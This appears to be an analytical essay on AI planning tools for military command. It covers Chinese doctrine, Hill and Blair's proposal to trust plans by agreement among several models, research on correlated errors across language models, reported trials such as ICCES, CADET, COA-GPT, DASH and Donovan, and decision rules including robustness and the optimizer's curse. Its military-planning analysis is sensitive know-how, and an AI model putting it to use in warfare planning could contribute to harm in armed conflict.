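*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a survey by the American research organisation CNA, found that most Chinese writers expect people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, with only limited control over machines at the tactical level, though a minority disagree. Many in the majority draw on Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars. Some of their arguments resemble Clausewitz's, such as the claim that war is ultimately about influencing a human enemy. Another argument is that people will always have to design and produce the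 weapons, but this is weak because designing a weapon is a different job from commanding it.

Chinese engineers study planning tools much like the American ones. In *Review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational scheme*, Jiao, Luo and colleagues (2026) at China's National University of Defense Technology compare ways for software to recommend an operational plan. They describe traditional scoring methods as easy to understand but too dependent on assumptions and expert judgement. Search-based methods are fast and can handle constraints, but have trouble with uncertainty. The journal received the review in October 2023, so it contains little about recent language models.

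PLA Daily's editors check articles against military and party positions, according to the translator's notes to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, which the paper published in January 2025. Its columns are therefore good evidence of the official line but weaker evidence of what a headquarters would do in a war. They contain no evidence that China plans to hand command to software. But the argument about the enemy doesn't depend on China doing so, because a Chinese commander could keep full formal authority and still gain most of the advantage in speed by approving every computed plan within a minute.

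### Plans that nobody can explain

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) consider a case in which a tool's best plan looks like a blunder, so a commander may be less willing to rely on it than on a plan that looks sensible. Hill holds a chair of management at the US Army War College, and Blair is an Army officer at US Army Cyber Command.

They expect advanced AI to devise strategies that people could not, because it can find faint patterns in huge amounts of data and can learn by playing against itself, without human precedents. They also think commanders will find more creative plans harder to understand, since such plans will break the rules of thumb that officers use to recognise a good one. Asking the tool for its reasons would not solve this. It might give a plausible account that has little to do with how it reached the plan, and nobody could check the account properly during a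 battle. The commander must then either act on a plan without understanding it or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who accepts such plans.

One of their examples is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War. General Ulysses Grant proposed to leave his supply depots behind, march between two enemy forces and attack the city of Vicksburg from the rear, although military convention called for secure supply lines and a safe base. General William Sherman, one of Grant's best subordinates, thought the army was walking into a trap, but he obeyed, and Vicksburg fell.

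Their other main example comes from Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In the second game, expert commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, but it proved pivotal, and AlphaGo won the game. Hill and Blair expect commanders to encounter military versions of Move 37.

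The two examples show different things. Sherman understood Grant's plan well enough to say exactly how it might fail, so Vicksburg shows that a sound plan can look reckless, not that it can be impossible to explain. Commanders don't need to know how a tool calculated a plan. It matters more that they know why the plan should work, what it assumes about the enemy and what would ruin it. A tool could often supply this information, and the staff could check the assumptions one at a time. Hill and Blair's dilemma is real for plans whose advantage comes from thousands of small effects and can't be explained briefly. But Hill and Blair give no measurements showing that creative plans are generally like this, and many clever ideas are hard to find but easy to check.

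### Two gates borrowed from the artillery

Hill and Blair want commanders to base trust on agreement between machines. In "calibration by consensus", several independently developed systems, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, work on the same problem, and the plan can go forward if their answers match. Hill and Blair model this on field artillery, where a gun crew fires only when separately calculated firing data agree within a set tolerance.

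"Calibration by disagreement" uses the cases where the systems differ. An artillery observer expects the first shell to miss and corrects the aim using the size and direction of the miss. Similarly, if four tools recommend the ford and a fifth recommends the bridge, the staff should find out why. The fifth may have a newer forecast of rain in the hills, or it may have misread the map. Both checks would run at machine speed, and people would step in only when the systems differed.

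The comparison with artillery is weaker than it looks. Firing data have one correct answer, which physics determines, and two people who calculate it separately will rarely make the same mistake. Two good plans for taking a junction may have little in common, so someone must decide what counts as a match. An artillery observer can also see where the shell lands, whereas when two tools disagree about the river crossing, the staff learns that their answers differ but not which is better.

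The consensus gate depends above all on independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the relevant formula. If two systems are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two tools each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether vehicles can cross the ford tonight, and each is wrong 10% of the time.

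| Correlation between errors | Chance that both are wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If two tools make independent errors, an answer they agree on is about eight times less likely to be wrong than one tool's answer. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, agreement only halves the risk, and at a correlation of 1 the second tool adds nothing.

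### How often different models make the same mistake

Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

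Agreement among many models can also mislead. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. From the models' average correlation of 0.391, Kohli calculates that their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). The panel's majority was right 72% of the time overall, but 90.9% of the time when all nine gave the same answer. Such agreement would therefore give a commander some useful evidence, but much less than agreement among nine independent opinions.

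Newer models share weaknesses too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times the rate that correlations between pairs of models would predict. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 cases, but Chen also proves that correlations between pairs can't be used to work out how often a whole group will fail together. An army could therefore compare its tools two at a time, find them reasonably different and still miss a weakness common to all of them.

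Spiro's study of forecasts is closer to a commander's problem, because it concerns events in the world. The errors of the three models had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of that is unavoidable, since two forecasters who correctly give a coin a 50% chance of heads will both be off by the same amount however it lands. But Spiro cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which suggests that the unpredictability of events doesn't fully explain the correlation between the models.

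Buying tools from different companies would do little to stop them making the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights, using simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models treated as true was only slightly lower, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for models from different families. Choosing a more accurate tool would help more, because two tools can't both be wrong more often than the better one is.

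These studies all tested language models, and none tested battle plans. A language model, an optimisation program and a system trained by reinforcement learning would probably differ from one another much more, as Hill and Blair could reply, but all three would still receive the same intelligence. If a scout reports the wrong depth for the ford, or the enemy sets out dummy guns, all three may recommend the same bad plan.

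### Would the gates have stopped Grant?

A consensus gate is also likely to reject the plans that Hill and Blair most admire. Suppose five independent tools each have a 90% chance of producing an ordinary sound plan. All five will agree on it about 59% of the time. If each has only a 30% chance of producing a plan as unusual as Grant's, all five will agree on it about once in 400 attempts, and at least three will agree on it only 16% of the time.

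Making the planning tools more alike would make them more likely to agree on something surprising, but their agreement would be weaker evidence because the tools would be less independent.

Voting can discard correct minority answers when questions have known answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models an open-ended task, asking each one 50 times for a metaphor about time. The answers fell into two main groups, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

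Language models also seem to respond to questions about war in similar ways. In the geopolitical simulations of *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), all the models gave mainly cooperative, rule-based reasons for their choices and differed more in degree than in direction. *The Prompt War* (2025) tested several older models on decisions about military intervention. Their average answers varied widely, but strong public support at home was one of the main influences on every model's answers. These similarities may reflect good sense, but they suggest that a panel of language models would seldom produce five different strategies, let alone agree on a brilliant, unusual one.

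If one tool proposed Grant's plan and four proposed something else, the disagreement gate would bring in a human, so the plan would not be lost. That person would then face the original dilemma of whether to back a strange plan that only one of five tools had proposed. Backing it would take the independence of mind that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear armies will lose.

The gate might work better if the staff showed the unusual plan to the other tools and asked each to defeat it, instead of waiting for them to produce it independently. A tool that would never have proposed leaving the supply depots may still be able to estimate how long the army could live off the land. The checks would be less independent, since every tool would start from the same plan, but they would test whether the plan works rather than how many tools came up with it.

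### From the Go board to the battlefield

AlphaGo played Move 37 even though, according to its developers, it estimated only about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. It chose the move because its search and its practice against itself indicated that the move would help it win. That practice was reliable because the rules of Go are fixed and fully known, so a program can play millions of simulated games that are equivalent to real ones.

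War can't be simulated as exactly as Go. A program can practise a river crossing a million times, but only in a model whose builders had to guess how mud slows trucks and when frightened troops run. A surprising plan from such a program may be a real discovery, like AlphaGo's Move 37, or it may exploit a mistake in the model, and the two can look the same. The result of the game also gave a clear test of AlphaGo's move within hours, whereas nobody can replay Vicksburg to find out how often Grant's plan would have worked.

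Hill and Blair also cite AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that mastered the video game StarCraft II with strategies that top players found extremely unusual. This is a better comparison, because StarCraft players can't see most of what their opponent is doing, and programs have learned to bluff in other games. But StarCraft still has fixed rules written by its designers. Lacey thinks the US military can make up for the lack of such rules in war with data from recorded exercises, tests and thousands of simulations. Such data would teach a tool a great deal about American units but less about a real enemy, because other Americans usually play the enemy in exercises.

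Machines' success in games therefore carries over best to the parts of war that depend mostly on physics and arithmetic, such as aiming guns, routing aircraft or scheduling supply convoys. It also shows that machines can find good strategies that experts overlook, so a commander planning a whole campaign has enough reason to examine a strange plan before rejecting it. Sherman went along with Grant's plan because he knew and trusted him. To trust a planning tool in a similar way, commanders would need to see it repeatedly succeed on problems much closer to war than Go.

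## How have planning tools performed against human staffs?

Armed forces have compared planning tools with human staffs since at least 2000, on problems much closer to war than Go is. The tools have nearly always been faster. It is harder to say whether their plans were better, because most trials were small and almost none tested the plans against an opponent trying to win.

### Officers supply the idea and software the detail

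In fiscal year 2000 a US Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, tested a set of linked prototypes called ICCES (the Integrated Course of Action Critiquing and Elaboration System). Officers sketched a course of action on a screen and described it in sentences the software could interpret. A planner called CADET then worked out which unit would do each task and when, how the enemy might react, how much fuel the brigade would burn and what losses to expect. It put the results in a synchronisation matrix, a table with time periods across the top and functions such as manoeuvre, intelligence and supply down the side.

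*AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes a trial of the planning tool ICCES. Eight majors and lieutenant colonels, with 11 to 23 years of service, learned the system in four hours. The experimenters divided them into two groups of four with roughly equal skills. The next day, one group planned a brigade operation by hand while the other used ICCES. The day after, the groups swapped methods and planned a similar operation. Each group had to produce three courses of action and a detailed matrix for the one it preferred.

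The officers using ICCES changed only 10 to 15% of the entries in the matrix it produced. Their edited plans compared well with the handmade ones, and war-gaming gave similar estimates of time and losses for both. The laboratory thought such a tool could save a staff several hours. Rasch and colleagues make no statistical claim because, with two groups planning twice, they could not separate the tool's effect from differences in personality, teamwork and practice.

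They interpret the small number of edits as agreement with the plan. But they also found that the officers had trouble understanding the matrix, which was unusually large and detailed. The officers may have made few edits for that reason.

Some soldiers had feared that such tools would make plans less imaginative and easier for an enemy to predict. The experimenters saw no sign of this, which they attributed to the officers having devised the basic concept themselves. ICCES was deliberately designed to leave that step to them. In the river example, the officers would have chosen between the ford and the bridge, and the software would have worked out which battalion crossed when. The trial therefore did not test whether software would produce a good concept or a predictable one.

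*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) reports a more careful test of CADET alone. The experimenters took five brigade attacks from Army exercises and the matrices the original staffs had made. CADET produced its own matrices from the same sketches, and a retired officer edited 2 or 3% of the entries. The experimenters then made a disguised copy of every matrix, tidying the human ones to look like computer output and adding spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to CADET's.

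Nine officers, most of them serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four of the 20 packages without knowing whether CADET or a human staff had produced them. On the ten-point scale, 5 meant the typical quality of current practice. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2.

Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET performed on a par with the staffs, but the test was too small to establish this. Nine judges each graded four packages, which gave 36 grades, or 18 for each side. If the grades were independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.96 × 2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 1.3 points, so CADET could have been noticeably worse or better than the staffs. How the plans looked may have affected the grades more than who produced them. The human plans averaged 3.9 in their original style and about 5.0 after tidying, although this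 difference could also be due to chance.

The saving in time is much more convincing. CADET ran for less than two minutes and the officer spent about 20 minutes editing, for a total of 0.4 person-hours. People familiar with similar exercises estimated that a staff would have needed about 16. The 0.4 excludes the time spent entering the sketch, but even if that took an hour and a staff needed only half the estimated time, CADET would still have been more than five times faster. Its designers achieved this speed by giving up any claim that its plans were optimal.

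### A language model crosses a river

COA-GPT, the Army's experimental language-model planner, also generates the concept. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested it in a modified version of StarCraft II. A force of 16 units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The planner used GPT-4 Turbo, or a related model that could also read a map image, and gave each unit a single order at the start. An expert human played the same mission 15 times and could steer the units with a mouse and keyboard throughout.

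The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. Some versions also received one or two corrections from a person, such as an instruction to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. The best version's average score was 3.4% below the expert's but higher than those of the earlier reinforcement-learning systems. That is a good result for a planner that couldn't change its orders once the battle began. But COA-GPT's force suffered heavier losses than the others, while the expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most.

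The score reflects only part of that difference. A player gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or sent back across. A unit that crossed and was then destroyed therefore scored zero, the same as one that never moved. Seizing the objective earned no points in itself. A commander who put more weight on casualties would have ranked the human further ahead.

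The enemy was also very simple. Its ground units went to fixed positions and fired at anything in range, and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. Such an enemy can't learn from a predictable attacker or fall for a feint. A current model might well outscore the expert, but a higher score against the same defenders would not show that it could beat a human opponent.

### The Air Force's sprints

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and a team of military programmers spent a week or two writing tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. A "course of action" in these experiments covered less than a brigade's plan. It might set out how a bomber should reach a target and which tankers, jammers and other aircraft should support it.

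In DASH-1, crews decided what they could and should do about something on the battlefield, such as attack it, rescue it or resupply it. They worked through one scenario without the new tools and then a similar one with them. The Air Force's official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that the average decision took a seventh of the time with the tools. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did and made errors about as often. But the crews used the tools second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The ICCES trial partly guarded against this by having one group use its tool first and the other use it second.

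In DASH-2, people and software tools matched weapons to targets. People took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action and the tools took about eight seconds to produce ten, making the tools about 400 times faster per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude, who helped to run the programme, told reporters that some of the machine's plans wouldn't have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A tired officer could easily miss such an error in a list of plausible options.

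The official account is more favourable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and adds that one change to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true if the human crews also made many mistakes.

Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, someone would have to find the 90 invalid solutions in each set of 300. Checking also uses up much of the time saved. If an officer needs one minute to check each machine plan, ten plans take about ten minutes, and the tool goes from being 400 times faster than the crew to about five times faster.

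### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

In September 2025, DASH-3 compared tools that generate whole courses of action with American, Canadian and British personnel working on the same kinds of problem. Seven teams, six of them from industry, supplied the tools. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard.

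Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, described its conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and gave the crews an hour to work under pressure. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents, and the crews forgot or misremembered much of what was in them. The makers of the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use.

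The result still has some value despite these conditions, because staffs in a real war also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and some of their members are junior. The comparison shows that a tool with well-prepared data can beat people who have only just encountered the problem, but not how the tool would do against an experienced staff using its own systems, or with data that nobody had time to clean.

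The comparison also sets the best tool's 97% against the 48% for the people as a whole. If seven tools each submitted 20 plans, and each plan had an 80% chance of being viable, the best tool would score about 91% on average, purely by luck. This effect is far too small to explain the 49-point gap, but an air force that bought the winning tool should expect it to do somewhat worse next time.

The DASH-3 simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so people introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. A high score in DASH-3 is therefore weak evidence that the tools had learned to avoid the DASH-2 mistake of planning to use infrared weapons in cloud. The organisers saw no hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact), but a participating lieutenant described some outputs as "about 80% solutions", useful as a starting point.

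Breaking Defense also reports that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to reach an executable plan. If each step independently had a 97% chance of going right, all 13 would go right only 67% of the time. People or later steps might catch some of the earlier errors.

The Air Force has since begun to link the steps, joining three of them in May 2026 in an experiment called MASH, again with six companies and a military team. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain who had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could do five or six in that time with the software. That is one crew's experience, after a week of practice and with the developers sitting behind the operators to make changes. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force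 combine multiple AI tools* reports that analysts were still working on the data but saw a similar gain in speed. The latest DASH event, covered in September by Edwards (2026) in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, collected data on the operators' workload. The accounts of both events leave out the share of viable plans, so they don't confirm the 97%.

### Guessed march tables at the Army War College

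The US Army War College had a much worse experience with a language model, Scale AI's Donovan, which it used in a week-long secret war game in late May 2025. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that when players needed movement times, Donovan would guess them instead of calculating them. It also couldn't reason about geography, and it lost track of earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory. In the river example, guessed march times could put the infantry at the ford an hour before the guns were ready to support it. Donovan didn't improve because the programme that funded its licences didn't cover repairs.

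*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) identifies the model Donovan ran in the college's July trials as GPT-4o. That model was then more than a year old and is far behind those of late 2026, so its failures in arithmetic are poor evidence of what current models can do. They are better evidence of how the models available to a headquarters may perform, since a classified network can be slow to receive new software.

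On 18 July a team in a Pacific war game asked Donovan, an AI tool, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players took half an hour to notice, and even then one of them deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. A model newer than GPT-4o might not have made that mistake, but players might still defer to it, because people may check a tool less as it becomes more reliable. This was one team on one day, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

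They draw a bigger conclusion from an exercise on 1 July, in which student strategists planned a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Donovan never raised Taiwan, and they take this as a sign that language models cannot reason about the unforeseen. But the scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and the students missed it too. The lead facilitator, who had seen earlier classes do the exercise, noticed the omission. If anything, the episode is evidence in favour of experienced people over both students and software.

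Another Army school, the Command and General Staff College, was happier with the results of the AI planning exercise it ran in November 2025. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that novice planners got through more work and applied doctrine more deeply. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) shows staff groups meeting to check the enemy reactions the AI had predicted. A similar check might have caught the missing resources in July.

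### How much time does a whole headquarters save?

Thunderforge, the Pentagon project for commands in the Pacific and Europe, is meant for much larger plans. The prototype combines Scale AI's software agents with a platform from the defence company Anduril and a Microsoft language model, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reported that Indo-Pacific Command planned to use it in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy.

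In an advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, the vendor Scale AI promises to cut planning time by 36% and refers to results from the two commands. The advertisement doesn't say what the company compared, how many staffs took part or whether the faster plans were as good. In a separate paper, Scale AI says that military pilot programmes produce "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and purchases.

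Still, a 36% saving is more believable for a whole headquarters than anything like the 400-fold speed-up in DASH-2. If a tool makes one part of the work k times faster, and that part took a share s of the total time, the new total is (1 − s) + s/k of the old one. Suppose that generating and analysing courses of action takes 40% of a staff's time. A tool that does it 400 times faster reduces the total to 0.6 + 0.4/400, or about 60% of the original, because the staff still has to wait for information, argue about the mission and brief the commander. If the brigade at the river cut its eight hours of planning by 36%, its battalions would have almost three more hours to prepare.

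### What the trials scored

None of the trials measured quality by whether a plan would beat a capable opponent.

| Trial | Source of the basic concept | Measure of quality | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCES | Officers | Number of edits, and estimates of time and losses | Whether the officers understood what they accepted |
| CADET | Officers | Grades from nine officers | Whether the plan would have worked |
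| COA-GPT | Language model, in some versions with human corrections | Points in a video game | An enemy who adapts |
| DASH-2 | Crews or tools | Whether a weapon suited its target | Which suitable weapon was best |
| DASH-3 | Crews or tools | Whether a plan was viable and tactically valid | How good a viable plan was |

A viable plan is one a force could carry out. The ford plan and the bridge plan may both be viable, so a tool could score 100% on viability and still rank the wrong one first. The defenders might also be waiting at whichever crossing the tool chose.

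The gap in DASH-3 is so large, though, that viability probably does affect the outcome. If plans that aren't viable always fail and the tool's viable plans succeed half the time, the tool succeeds in 48.5% of cases. To match it, people whose plans are viable 48% of the time would have to succeed with practically every viable plan. An experienced staff might do that on a familiar problem, or might notice an unworkable plan and fix it before anyone flew. For hurried crews facing unfamiliar problems, the tool looks like the better choice.

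The trials provide almost no evidence on whether a commander should depart from a computed plan. Officers edited 10 to 15% of ICCES's entries, and one officer edited 2 or 3% of CADET's, but nobody graded the unedited plans, so the trials don't show whether these small departures helped.

### An experiment with an enemy who wants to win

A better experiment would test the plans in mock battles, with experienced officers commanding the defence. These officers would have their own planning tools and a strong incentive to win. Before each battle, the organisers would agree on how to score it, based on what the higher commander wanted and what losses were acceptable.

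To find out where any advantage comes from, the organisers could assign teams at random to four methods:

| | Staff works out the detail | Tool works out the detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff invents the concept** | Traditional planning | The ICCES method |
| **Tool invents the concept** | Staff develops the tool's idea | Fully computed plan |

If the fully computed plans did no better than the ICCES method, the tool's advantage would come from arithmetic rather than ideas. The developers would have to finish their tools before seeing the scenarios, and the organisers would report every tool's results, not only the best one's. The defenders could study earlier battles between rounds. If a method won at first and then began to lose, its plans were probably too predictable.

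Cases where a commander rejects the computed plan need a separate test. Each time, the organisers would run the commander's plan and the computer's against different groups of defenders who had seen neither. After enough cases, they would know how often the commander's plan did better.

This would be expensive because it would take many battles. Distinguishing a method that wins 70% of its battles from one that wins 50% takes about 90 battles for each method by the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm). Distinguishing 60% from 50% takes nearly 400 for each. The ICCES trial consisted of four planning sessions. Organisers could save money by having people command both sides while a simulator moves the units, but they would need a simulator that none of the tools had trained in, or a tool might win by exploiting the simulator's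 quirks.

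## When is the plan a computer ranks first the wrong one to carry out?

Without such an experiment, nobody can say how often commanders do better than their tools. But simple arithmetic shows several ways a computed plan can be the wrong choice, even if the enemy doesn't try to predict it. A plan is wrong if, given what the commander could have known at the time, another plan would have served the purpose better. Failure alone doesn't make it wrong, since a plan with an 80% chance of success fails one time in five and may still have been the best available.

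### A plan that depends on the river

Suppose the ford plan has an 80% chance of success if vehicles can ford the river and a 20% chance if they can't. The bridge plan depends much less on the water, and its chances are 65% and 60%. If p is the chance that vehicles can ford the river, the overall chances of success are:

- Ford plan: 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p
- Bridge plan: 0.65p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.05p

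The ford plan leads only if p exceeds about 73%. If the forecast puts p at 80%, a tool ranks the ford plan first, by 68% to 64%. If p is actually 60%, the bridge plan is better, by 63% to 56%.

To justify choosing the bridge, a commander who doubts the forecast needs a reason to think it is too high, or a reason not to go by the average. Doubt alone isn't enough, because if the commander thinks p is equally likely to be 60% or 90%, the average is 75% and the ford plan still leads slightly (65% to 63.75%).

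Paul Davis's review of work at RAND, an American research organisation that advises the Pentagon, gives a reason not to choose a plan by its average result (RAND, 2012). Under "deep uncertainty", analysts are unsure which model to use, what the probabilities are or how to value the outcomes, so an average based on those probabilities is unreliable too. RAND recommends seeking a robust plan, one that does acceptably well even if important assumptions turn out false, and considers such hedging more valuable than the last small gains from optimising for the expected case. Davis also thinks analysts should do more than list their assumptions, wait for the policymaker to acknowledge them and then present the results. The policymaker may find every assumption reasonable and still not learn what happens if one of them is false.

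*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied this approach to choosing a mix of munitions. The method tests each plan in a wide range of plausible futures and identifies the conditions in which the plan misses its goals. A staff could find the weak point of the ford plan by hand, but it would need a computer to do the same for a plan with hundreds of uncertain quantities.

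Sometimes the best plan is one that changes with the facts. If scouts can test the river before the brigade commits itself, the brigade can use the ford when it is passable and the bridge when it isn't. If the forecast gives an 80% chance that the ford is passable, this plan succeeds 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76% of the time, eight percentage points more than the ford plan. Keeping both routes open would lower the chance of success somewhat, but if it did so by less than eight points, a tool that compared only fixed plans would miss the best plan and rank a worse one first.

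### Choosing without a probability

A commander who has no probability worth using can still choose a plan by one of several rules. Maximin selects the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret compares each plan with the best plan for each set of conditions that could occur, and selects the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. Adding a helicopter raid that has a 61% chance of success whatever the state of the river shows how the two rules differ.

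| Plan | Success if the river is fordable | Success if it isn't | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 80% | 20% | 20% | 41 points |
| Bridge | 65% | 60% | 60% | 15 points |
| Helicopter raid | 61% | 61% | 61% | 19 points |

Maximin selects the raid plan, and minimax regret selects the bridge plan. Neither rule uses the probability of each condition, which is an advantage when the probabilities are unknown but a serious fault otherwise. If there were a 99% chance that the river was fordable, the ford plan would succeed 79% of the time and the bridge plan 65%, but neither rule would select the ford plan.

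Another approach is to ask how good the plan has to be. Ben-Haim (2015), in *Dealing with uncertainty in strategic decision-making*, advises defence planners to identify their essential goals and choose the option that achieves them across the widest range of surprises. If the division needs at least an even chance of taking the junction, the ford plan is acceptable only if p is at least 50%, but the bridge plan is acceptable at any p. Relying on the favourable forecast makes more sense when the goal is more demanding. If the division needs a 66% chance, the bridge plan can never provide it, but the ford plan can if p is at least 77%.

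Ben-Haim's method is a form of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, point out that Simon was describing when to stop a search. A staff that develops plans one at a time can save hours of work by stopping at the first plan that meets a set standard. This reasoning doesn't apply once several plans are finished, because choosing a good-enough plan over one that is better whatever the river does saves no work.

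Mogensen and Thorstad also suspect that planners who choose for robustness bring probabilities back in without noticing. Suppose a staff prefers the bridge plan because it does acceptably in both possible futures, while the ford plan does so in only one. If the staff then splits "the river is fordable" into ten depths, the ford plan does acceptably in ten futures out of eleven, though the river is the same. Counting futures gives each one equal weight, which is very close to calling them equally likely. A staff that says it has no probabilities should therefore check how it drew up its list. The objection doesn't affect a plan that is acceptable in every future, as the bridge plan is here.

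### Why the top score is usually too high

A tool's scores are estimates, and the score of the top-ranked plan is likely to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose 20 plans each have a true 60% chance of success, and the tool's estimates have independent random errors with a standard error (a measure of their typical size) of 8 percentage points. The estimates are right on average, but the tool picks the highest. The largest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so the winning plan will score about 60 + 1.87 × 8 = 75%.

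| Number of equally good plans | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

A tool that scores thousands of options therefore tends to score its top-ranked plan too high. If it scored all 13,824 ways of sending three battalions across the river, and all were equally good, the top score would be too high by about 3.9 standard errors.

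Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect is general. Let W be the plan with the highest score and T the plan that is truly best. W's score is at least as high as T's, and W's true value is no higher than T's. The difference between score and true value is therefore at least as large for W as for T. If the tool's estimates are right on average, T's score equals its true value on average, so W's score is on average at least as high as its true value.

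The overestimate shrinks when the plans differ in true value. With three plans whose true values are one standard error apart, it falls from 0.85 to 0.54 standard errors, and the tool picks the best plan 73% of the time. With a gap of two standard errors, it falls to 0.21, and the tool picks the best plan 92% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007); a faulty simulation in the original paper had made the effect look much smaller. Errors that affect all the plans' scores also reduce the overestimate. If the tool has the wrong figure for the strength of the defence, all the scores may rise together, which gives no plan an advantage.

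An inflated score does not by itself make the top-ranked plan the wrong choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is overestimating how well the chosen plan will do, rather than choosing badly. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and the commander has no other reason to prefer one plan, the top-ranked plan is still the best bet. But an inflated score can mislead a commander who is deciding whether to attack at all. Suppose a division will attack only if the chance of success is at least 70%. If the estimate is 75% but the true chance is 60%, the division will attack when it should have waited.

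When some estimates are less certain than others, the ranking itself can be wrong. A reader's comment on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One is labelled 50, which is accurate to within a coin. The labels on the other nine may be off by up to 19 coins, and the highest of them is 60. The box labelled 60 looks best, but all nine hold 45 coins. An unusual plan may be like one of those nine boxes, because the tool has less data on it and its estimate can be further off.

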